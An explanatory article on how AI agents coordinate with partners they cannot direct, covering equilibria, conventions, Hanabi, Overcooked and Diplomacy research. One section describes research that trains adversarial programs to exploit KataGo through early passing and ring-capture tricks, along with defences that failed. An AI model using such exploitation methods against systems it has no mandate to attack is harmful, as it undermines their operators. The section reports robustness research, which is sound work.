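# Coordinating with a Partner You Cannot Direct: How Cooperative Games Differ from Adversarial Ones

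## What does it mean to share a goal with a partner you cannot direct?

In some games the players win or lose together. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence study these games because a shared goal does not determine what each player should do. Each player chooses only its own actions, and its best choice depends on what the others will choose.

Suppose two cooks want to serve as many soups as they can, but they cannot talk and a long counter divides their kitchen. One can reach the onions and clean dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving hatch. To serve a soup, the first cook must pass onions and a dish across the counter, and the second must cook the soup, fill the dish and deliver it. Even though they share a goal, the first cook may put down a dish while the second is waiting for an onion, or the second may wait at one end of the counter while onions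 pile up at the other. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a kitchen of this kind to test whether artificial agents can work with people.

### Games, policies and conventions

A game, in the technical sense, has players, actions available to each, and a rule that gives each player a number, called a reward, based on everyone's actions. Longer games also have a state, such as the positions of the cooks and the contents of the pots, which changes as the players act. A policy is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of actions, for every situation an agent can observe. When agents see only part of the state, a policy usually needs memory. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes such a policy as πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ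 given hᵢ, the history of its own actions and observations, which excludes anything only its partner has seen.

The smallest games fit in a table. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), A and B must each pick one of two restaurants, and they care only about having dinner together. Each cell gives A's reward and then B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
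|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-payoff game because all players receive the same reward in every cell. Now suppose B owes A money and would rather not be found.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A goes to Fabio's | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The second table is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker have this structure.

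A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest expected reward, given the other player's policy. If B is certain to be at Luigi's, A's best response in either table is to go to Luigi's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. If U_A(π_A, π_B) is A's expected reward, the pair (π_A, π_B) is an equilibrium when U_A(π′_A, π_B) ≤ U_A(π_A, π_B) for every other policy π′_A, and the same holds for B.

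The debt game has one equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin and each earns 0 on average. The dinner game has three. Both players can go to Luigi's, both can go to Fabio's, or both can toss a coin, in which case they meet half the time and each earns ½ on average. The coin-tossing equilibrium is worse than the other two, but neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The two good equilibria cause a different difficulty. If A plays its part of the Luigi's equilibrium and B plays its part of the Fabio's equilibrium, each follows a policy from a perfect solution, but together they earn nothing. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that players in those games can take their parts from different equilibria without losing anything, so an agent that finds any equilibrium is guaranteed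 a minimum payoff against any opponent. An agent in the dinner game has no such guarantee.

"Always Luigi's" is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner follows it too. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, defining a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another regularity would have worked as well, and self-perpetuating because nobody has reason to abandon it while the others follow it. Driving on the right is the usual example. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Tyler Burge objected that this credits people with too much insight. An isolated society might believe that its language is the only possible one, but the language would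 still be conventional. Burge's version seems to fit artificial agents better, since an agent can follow a convention without ever encountering an alternative.

Partners can use conflicting conventions without either noticing. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of language models to agree on a route through a maze when each model saw only about half of the maze's cells. In one dialogue between two copies of grok-3, the first gave positions as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages gave no sign of the mismatch.

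### Controllers, trained teams and strangers

Most of the artificial agents in this field learn their policies by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Over millions of steps, an agent that starts out acting randomly can learn a good policy. It also needs other players to train with, and the easiest to obtain are copies of itself. This is called self-play, and every improvement in the agent's policy also improves the other players. If the process converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, credit self-play with producing superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker.

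Whether self-play suits a common-payoff game depends on how the players come together. In the simplest arrangement, a single controller sees everything any player sees and picks an action for each. A program that controls both cooks doesn't have to predict what either will do, but it has more actions to choose from. With six actions per cook, there are 36 joint actions at each step for two cooks and 1,296 for four. Amato gives this exponential growth as the main drawback of central control.

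More often, agents train together and then act apart, which is called centralized training for decentralized execution. During training, the designers may use any information they like, including the other agents' policies and a shared estimate of how well the group is doing. Afterwards, each agent has only its own history to go on. When all agents see the full state, the time needed to find the best joint policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When each has only a private view, the problem is NEXP-complete, which in practice means the time grows roughly doubly exponentially. But agents that trained together can rely on the choices they settled on in training, so if they settled on Luigi's, both will go there.

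A partner becomes someone the agent cannot direct only when the two are strangers, who have not rehearsed together. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several bystanders run to help. They need to call an ambulance, check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak the same language. Their interests coincide completely, but they have had no chance to divide the work beforehand.

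*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces such cases to three assumptions. First, the players have no prior coordination, so nobody has assigned them roles or trained them together. Second, the agent has no control over its partners, so it cannot rewrite their policies or change how they learn. Third, all players share an objective. Partners may also have other goals that do not conflict with it, so the survey covers more than common-payoff games.

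An agent can influence a partner it doesn't control. A cook who puts an onion on the counter changes what the other cook is likely to do next, but the other cook's own policy determines the reaction. Stone and colleagues make the same point with a partner that knows less than the agent and simply repeats whatever has worked best so far. The agent can't improve this partner first, because somebody else programmed it, perhaps long ago. The agent can only choose its own actions with the partner's habits in mind.

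More computing power would not remove the difficulty either. A faster computer helps a trained team because the team faces a search problem. Two strangers who have solved the dinner game completely know that Luigi's and Fabio's are equally good, but they still don't know which one the other will choose unless something outside the payoff table, such as a famous name, makes one restaurant stand out.

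### Time to learn about the partner

The more time an agent has, the more it can do about that missing fact. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar partners without prior agreement but can usually learn about them during play. A footballer in a pick-up game can watch the others for a few minutes, then move to the centre if they are weaker or into a supporting role if they are stronger. Stone and colleagues proposed measuring this skill by replacing a random member of a randomly drawn competent team with the agent, then adding up the scores over many tasks and teams. Of two agents, the one with the higher total is the better ad hoc partner.

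Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner from the first move, with no earlier joint training or shared history. Hu and colleagues define the problem as one where the agent has no time to update the policy it learned in training, and where the partner's designers were also preparing for strangers. They give the example of several firms whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. The firms can agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on the particular strategies it produces. An ad hoc agent, by contrast, has to cope with partners whose designers may never have considered strangers.

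Researchers distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in different ways. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards, and do not mention time in that definition. Distinguishing the two by how long an agent can observe its partner is more useful for judging experiments, since an agent that can watch its partner for ten games needs different abilities from one that must act at once. The formal definition of zero-shot coordination is also unsettled. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalized the first informal version and found that its best solution relied on arbitrary tie-breaking, which the idea was meant to rule out.

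### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen, and researchers use a simplified version by Carroll and colleagues. A player puts three onions in a pot, the soup cooks for 20 timesteps, and a player then pours it into a dish and carries it to the serving area. All players receive a reward of 20 for each soup served. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. None of these six actions sends a message. Onions and dishes never run out. The standard test lasts 400 timesteps, and a score of 200 means the players served ten soups.

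The original study used five kitchens, and later work refers to them by name.

| Layout | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The space is small and the cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone, though collisions are no longer a problem |
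| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round, which is not obvious |

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three players, and four cards in a larger game.

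On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of the group's eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack brings a token back, up to a maximum of eight. If a player plays a card that does not fit next on its stack, the group loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or one round after somebody draws the last card.

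The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, and under the published rules it drops to 0 if the players lose all three lives. Bard and colleagues follow these rules but note that much previous research counted the cards played before the failure. Hu and colleagues also let players keep their points in their tests with people. Average scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

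Hints are too scarce to identify every card. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a game, while the players need to know the colour and rank of 25 cards. So good players read more into a hint than its literal content. If someone points out your only red card early in the game, it is probably a 1 that you can play, because they would have little reason to mention it otherwise. A newcomer can work that out but couldn't guess some other codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the newest card in the hand was playable. This works very well between two agents with the same code.

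### Self-play and cross-play scores

A self-play score is the average result when copies of one agent fill all the seats. A cross-play score is the average result when the agent plays with partners that were trained separately from it. A laboratory can measure both by training several agents with the same method from different random starting points, then testing every pairing, including each agent with a copy of itself. If J(A, B) is the average score with agent A in the first seat and agent B in the second, the scores form a square grid. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, where A = B, and the cross-play score is the mean of the other entries.

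Hu and colleagues filled in such a grid for two-player Hanabi using twelve agents, three from each of four network designs trained in separate runs, with 10,000 games per pairing. Agents trained with one strong method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The researchers regard cross-play as an easy first test of whether agents can work with people. They reason that if agents can't coordinate with others trained by the same method, they are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else. A high cross-play score supports a much weaker inference, because it can reflect habits that only agents trained by that method share as much as an ability to work with strangers.

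## Why does an opponent's mistake help you while a partner's mistake hurts you?

Programs that learn Go or poker by self-play never train with people, who play differently from the programs. Carroll and colleagues asked why this difference doesn't ruin the programs' play against human experts. They suggested that the programs are protected because the games are competitive, and illustrated the idea with two small game trees. In each tree, an agent goes left or right, then a human goes left or right, and the game ends with a number. A single set of numbers reproduces both of their cases.

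| | Human then goes left | Human then goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 |

Suppose first that the game is zero-sum, so each number is the agent's gain and the human's loss. The agent works backwards. If it goes left, a competent human will also go left, and the agent will get 1. If it goes right, a competent human will go left, and the agent will get 3. So the agent goes right and expects 3. If the human mistakenly goes right as well, the agent gets 7. A mistake can't leave the agent with less than 3, because 3 is the lowest number on that side of the tree.

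Now suppose both players receive the number. A competent human will choose 8 after a left move and 7 after a right move, so the agent goes left and expects 8. If the human then makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the tree. The agent expected the highest number on the left branch, so any mistake could only lower its score.

An agent that overlooks its partner's mistakes loses reward it was relying on, whereas overlooking an opponent's mistakes only makes it miss some extra reward. Let p be the probability that the human picks the wrong branch, whichever way the agent has gone. In the common-payoff game, going left earns 8 − 7p on average and going right earns 7 − 4p, so going right is better once p is above ⅓. An agent that assumes its partner is flawless goes left anyway. With p = ½ it averages 4.5, when it expected 8 and could have averaged 5 by going right. In the zero-sum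 game, going left earns 1 + 7p and going right earns 3 + 4p. An agent that assumes its opponent is flawless goes right, expecting 3. Going right is the better choice until p passes ⅔, and beyond that point it still earns more than 3.

### The guarantee against an opponent

In the zero-sum tree, the agent chose the move whose worst outcome was best. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, call this maxminimizing and explain it in two ways: the player may be a pessimist, or may be predicting that a capable opponent will answer well. Against an opponent, both lead to the same move, because whatever hurts the agent benefits the opponent. With a partner, they can lead to different moves. In the common-payoff tree, the pessimist goes right and is sure of at least 3, while an agent that predicts a capable partner goes left, expecting 8.

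When players choose at the same time, a good worst case usually requires some randomness. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v, which either player can enforce by choosing actions with suitable probabilities. Wolfram MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* gives the formula:

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

Here A is the table of the first player's rewards, and x and y list the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions. The left side is the highest average reward the first player can guarantee when the opponent responds to x with the most damaging y. The right side is the lowest average reward to which the second player can limit the first. The theorem is that the two sides are equal.

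In the debt game, where B is hiding from A, suppose A goes to Luigi's with probability p. A then earns 2p − 1 on average if B is at Luigi's and 1 − 2p if B is at Fabio's. The smaller of these is never above 0, and it equals 0 when p = ½. So the value of the game is 0, and A can guarantee that average by tossing a coin.

The guaranteed average of 0 is only a minimum. If B ate at Luigi's every night out of habit, A would still average 0 by tossing a coin, but could earn 1 after noticing the habit. An opponent's mistake doesn't always help a player who settles for the guarantee, but it cannot lower that player's average below the value of the game.

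Players in two-player zero-sum games can also take their parts from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, a property that Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called interchangeability. The proof takes only a few lines. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected reward, so that the second player receives −u(x, y), and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) both be equilibria. Since nobody gains by changing policy alone:

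- u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′), because the second player wants u to be small and does not gain by switching from y to y′.
- u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′), because the first player wants u to be large and does not gain by switching from x′ to x.
- u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y), because the second player does not gain by switching from y′ to y.
- u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y), because the first player does not gain by switching from x to x′.

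The chain begins and ends with u(x, y), so all four quantities equal the value v. The crossed pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium, because the first player cannot earn more than v against y′, which comes from an equilibrium worth v, and the second player, facing x, cannot bring the first player below v.

A player who learned x in one laboratory can therefore meet a player who learned y′ in another without either being worse off. Treutlein and colleagues add that this holds "at least when considering optimal opponents". Two equilibrium policies guarantee the same minimum payoff, but one may gain more than the other from a weak player's errors.

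### Where the proof fails for partners

In a common-payoff game the second player also wants u to be large, so the first and third inequalities reverse, and the chain no longer forces the four payoffs to be equal. It is still true that u(x, y′) is at most u(x, y) and at most u(x′, y′), so a crossed pair earns no more than either equilibrium, but there is no limit on how much less it can earn. In the dinner game it earns 0 instead of 1.

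Nash's paper contains a harsher version, in which two players receive 1 each if their choices match and −10 each if they don't. Nash listed the game as "unsolvable" because its equilibria are not interchangeable. Treutlein and colleagues give a physical example, in which two robots approach each other and must swerve to avoid a collision. Robots trained by self-play learn to swerve left in some runs and right in others. Each robot avoids crashing into copies of itself, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

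A skilled partner with a different convention can do as much damage as a clumsy one. The human in the game tree made a mistake by choosing a branch that was worse for everyone, but a robot that swerves left is following a policy that would be perfect if the others also swerved left.

### Treating a partner as an enemy

An agent in a common-payoff game can still get a worst-case guarantee by assuming that its partner wants to keep the reward low. Von Neumann's theorem then applies as before.

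Suppose an agent and its partner each pull one of n identical levers, and both earn 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent pulls lever i. With a partner who always pulls lever i, the agent earns pᵢ on average. The worst possible partner always pulls the lever the agent is least likely to pull. The n probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest cannot be more than 1/n. An agent that pulls all the levers equally often earns exactly 1/n on average, which is the most it can guarantee regardless of its partner. This guarantee is ½ with two levers and 0.1 with ten, although partners with a shared convention would earn 1 every time.

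The cautious agent also earns 1/n with every partner, whether that partner is a saboteur or someone who always pulls the third lever. It gives up all the benefit of a predictable partner to protect itself against someone who would be sacrificing their own reward. The same precaution is reasonable against B in the debt game, since B wants to be somewhere else. In Nash's matching game, the cautious policy is to choose at random, which guarantees an average of −4.5 when 1 was available.

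Planning for the worst possible partner sometimes gives an agent no guidance. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a soup alone. The worst partner stands still, so every policy scores 0, and a skilled cook does no better than one that never moves. To choose a better policy, an agent has to assume something about its partner, such as that the partner is competent, knows a certain convention, or will notice a lever that differs from the rest. Its reward then depends on whether the assumption is true.

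### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The minimax guarantee holds for equilibrium policies, so self-play provides it only if training comes close to an equilibrium policy. Researchers measure this distance by a policy's exploitability, the amount by which a best response beats the value of the game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to calculate exploitability exactly, but researchers can find a lower bound by training a program to beat a particular player and measuring how well it does.

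Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In ordinary play it is much stronger than any human. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that this handicap is worth an estimated 18 points and that Shin chose it because he thought people could not beat the program in an even game.

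Wang and colleagues trained their adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. In normal self-play, a program's search models the opponent as a copy of the program. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It started with a randomly initialized network and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

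The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected program, and it found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

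Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this adversary. With 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3%. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million steps and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without computer help.

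KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which such a ring was already forming. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and combines them, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

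| Defence | Search steps per move | Wins by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

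The rows for a single defence come from different adversaries, so they do not measure the effect of search alone. The 91% result came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and all the others used some form of the ring. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps, and each defended program did well against attacks it had already seen. A hybrid network, described in *ResTNet* (2024), also significantly reduced the ring attack's success rate, which had been about 70%. But none of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood an adversary trained against it.

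Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore strange positions, and it can settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works except when a group forms a ring. They don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

So an opponent's apparent mistakes are harmless only to a player near equilibrium. The adversary's moves would have been blunders against an amateur, and KataGo rated them that way even though it was the one in danger of losing. KataGo had failed to find the safe policy, which does exist in Go. In the dinner game, however, each player can find a perfect equilibrium and both can still go hungry.

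The two failures also differ in how easily they arise. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them. Hanabi agents can fail without an adversary. Even though each is trained to cooperate, agents from separate training runs can score very badly together.

### More than two players

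The guarantee also depends on there being only two players, so that whatever one loses the other gains. With three, one player's mistake can help another and hurt the third. Facebook AI illustrated the problem with the Lemonade Stand game when it announced Pluribus, its program for six-player poker. In Lemonade Stand, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, which they can be in infinitely many ways. If each works out an equilibrium alone and takes a place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced.

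Adding a third player can make a common-payoff game formally zero-sum. Suppose the dinner game includes a person who makes no choices and loses 2 whenever A and B meet. The rewards are then 1, 1 and −2 if A and B meet and all 0 if they don't, so they always add up to zero, but A and B have the same difficulty coordinating as before.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) identifies games with more than two players in which a broad class of self-play methods still produces policies with limited losses against new opponents. Such a game must split, at least approximately, into separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, in which the two rewards add up to a constant. Any equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in every contest. Games in which two players can combine against a third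 are unlikely to split this way.

Diplomacy is a game of that kind. Seven players command units on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position, or support another unit, including another player's. Players normally negotiate between turns, but researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which they cannot talk. Only one player can win outright, but it is hard to get far without cooperating. Suppose two players would both benefit from attacking a third. One must attack and the other must support that exact attack, and if they guess differently about who does which, the attack fails.

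Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA on this game without any human data. They also trained it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map, orders and winning condition. Comparing the two games therefore largely isolates the effect of the number of players.

A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA cannot evaluate them all. One neural network estimates how good a position is for each player, and another proposes promising sets of orders. DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, then changes the orders of neighbouring units to look for better sets. It adds any it finds to the proposals and recalculates the equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an idealized version of their learning method converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum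 games, but they had no such proof for seven players.

In the two-player variant, DORA played 26 games against top human players and took 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction that reduces the effect of chance. It won all 13 games as Austria. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but still exploitable. A program trained to beat it won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA could search for extra candidate orders during play.

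In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, each copy would score about one seventh (14.3%). SearchBot, an earlier program, combines search with networks trained on human games. The "human-started" program began with networks trained on human games and then learned by the same general method as DORA.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
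|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started program | 0.5% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

If the programs differed only in strength, the better one should do well on both sides of a pairing. The pairing of SearchBot with the human-started program fits that pattern, but the pairing of DORA with SearchBot does not, because each scores below one seventh as the outsider. The two DORA runs, which used the same method with different random starting points, don't fit it either. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria, each of which works well among copies but badly for a newcomer.

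The scores alone do not prove this. An outsider could also do badly without any clash of conventions, because a network can misjudge positions unlike any it saw in training. The two-player games suggest that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation, since DORA had never trained with people there either and still beat them. Games with more than two players do not always cause this trouble. Bakhtin and colleagues note that similar self-play methods have succeeded in six-player poker, where the theory guarantees no more than it does in Diplomacy.

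The human-started program did much better than DORA with human-like players, scoring 36.3% among six SearchBots where DORA scored 11.0%. In the version that worked best, it also kept drawing its candidate orders from the human-trained network throughout training, so it could not drift far from human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a more flexible method, which penalizes an equilibrium-finding algorithm more heavily the further its choices depart from those of a policy trained to imitate people. The result predicted human moves at least as accurately as imitation alone and played substantially better.

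## What happens when agents trained with themselves meet someone else?

DORA's poor scores among strangers could come from clashing conventions or unfamiliar positions. The same two explanations are possible in Overcooked, where the players have no opposed interests. Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, which compared agents trained with copies of themselves to agents trained with an imitation of a person.

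### Two imitations of a person

Reinforcement learning takes millions of timesteps, more than any person would sit through, so the researchers needed a program that plays like a person. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. They discarded games that were too short or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. This left between 12 (Forced Coordination) and 17 (Asymmetric Advantages) games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long.

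They turned these records into a player by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. A neural network receives a description of the kitchen, including how far away the nearest onion, dish and pot are, and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/N) Σₜ log π̂(aₜ | sₜ)

Here N is the number of recorded steps, and π̂(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gives to the action aₜ that the person took in state sₜ. The network learns what people did but not why, and it has nothing to copy in states that nobody reached. The cloned cooks sometimes repeated one action endlessly, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made any cook stuck in one place for three timesteps take a random action.

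An agent that trains and is tested with the same model of a human cook might do well only by learning that model's quirks. To avoid this, Carroll and colleagues randomly split the games people had played in each kitchen into two groups and trained a separate model to imitate the players in each group. Agents could train with one model, called BC. The other, called the human proxy, stood in for people in tests. In three of the kitchens, most of these models scored about as well with copies of themselves as an average person did with another person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored much lower.

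### Scores with the human proxy

The study compared six kinds of agent.

| Agent | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Reinforcement learning with copies of itself |
| Population-trained agent | Reinforcement learning in a group of three, in which a copy of the best agent with altered learning settings periodically replaces the worst |
| Joint planner | Searches for the best plan for both cooks, takes the first step, then plans again after seeing what the partner did |
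| Imitator | BC itself, with no further training |
| Human-aware learner | Reinforcement learning with BC as the partner |
| Human-aware planner | Searches for the best plan given the actions it predicts BC would take |

When the human-aware learner trained with a competent BC model from the beginning, it often left all the work to BC and never learned to cook well. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore started its training with self-play and gradually brought in BC.

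Each learned agent then played 400-timestep games with the proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents had done very well with their training partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the imitator, which had never been trained to earn reward. The human-aware learner did better than both.

A low score with the proxy does not by itself show that an agent was badly prepared, because the proxy is a mediocre cook and would hold back any partner. To measure this, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy it would meet in the test. If S is the self-play agent, G the gold-standard agent, H the proxy and J the average score of a pair, the self-play agent's loss splits into two parts:

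J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(G, H)] + [J(G, H) − J(S, H)]

The first bracket estimates how much of the loss comes from the proxy's weaknesses, since even an agent prepared for this partner loses that much. The second estimates how much the self-play agent loses because it prepared for a different partner. With invented scores, if S earns 200 with itself and 80 with the proxy, and G earns 140 with the proxy, then 60 points of the 120-point loss come from the proxy's weaknesses and 60 from the wrong preparation.

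The gold-standard agent usually scored lower than the self-play agents did with themselves, so the proxy's weaknesses explain part of the self-play agents' drop in score when they played with it. But the gold-standard agent scored far higher than the self-play agents did with the proxy, so training with the wrong partner also hurt them. The human-aware learner came closer to the gold standard, and its remaining shortfall reflects differences between BC and the proxy.

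The split is approximate because G's performance is limited by its training. In one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy even outscored a pair of trained agents. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the proxy's role there is hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

The planners gave similar results in the two kitchens where planning was fast enough to test. The joint planner beat the self-play agents when each played with itself, but when paired with the proxy it scored far below a planner that knew the proxy's policy. Much of the loss seemed to come from expecting its partner to waste no steps, when human play is much slower. The human-aware planner was also unreliable. It planned for a BC partner but played with the proxy, and because every player in these tests always chose its most likely action, the pair often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing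 for the rest of the game.

### Sixty people

BC and the proxy were trained with the same method on the same kind of data, so BC probably resembles the proxy more than a real person does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared games played by cloned models with the original human games in three of the kitchens, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play. An agent that does well with the proxy may therefore still do badly with people.

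Carroll and colleagues therefore tested three of the agents with 60 people recruited online. Each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people scored together.

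An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the three groups with the variation inside them, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49. If the agents were equally good, a ratio that large would arise about twice in a thousand studies. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware learner did better than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

These figures exclude 41 games in which the person did nothing, the game ended early, or the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With such games included, the result was F(2, 250) = 4.10. The paper reports p < .01, but this F value gives p of about .018. The advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, while the one over the self-play agent narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .06).

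The human-aware learner's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even when a person was in the way. People noticed this and moved aside, which the proxy cannot do. This mainly helps agents with rigid habits, since people have less to work around when an agent is flexible. The researchers also improved the agents' training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations, so the agents in the two sets of results are not exactly the same.

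### Waiting at one pot and colliding on a ring

Carroll and colleagues offer a speculative explanation of what went wrong, based on the recorded games. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, which has two pots, the self-play agents learned to use only the top one, while people used both. When a person began filling the bottom pot, the agent waited uselessly for them to deliver a soup from the top pot. The human-aware learner used whichever pot suited the situation.

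In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel round a central counter and collide if they go in opposite directions. For any given part of the job, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected movement in only one direction, but people had no such preference. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. The human-aware learner insisted on the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

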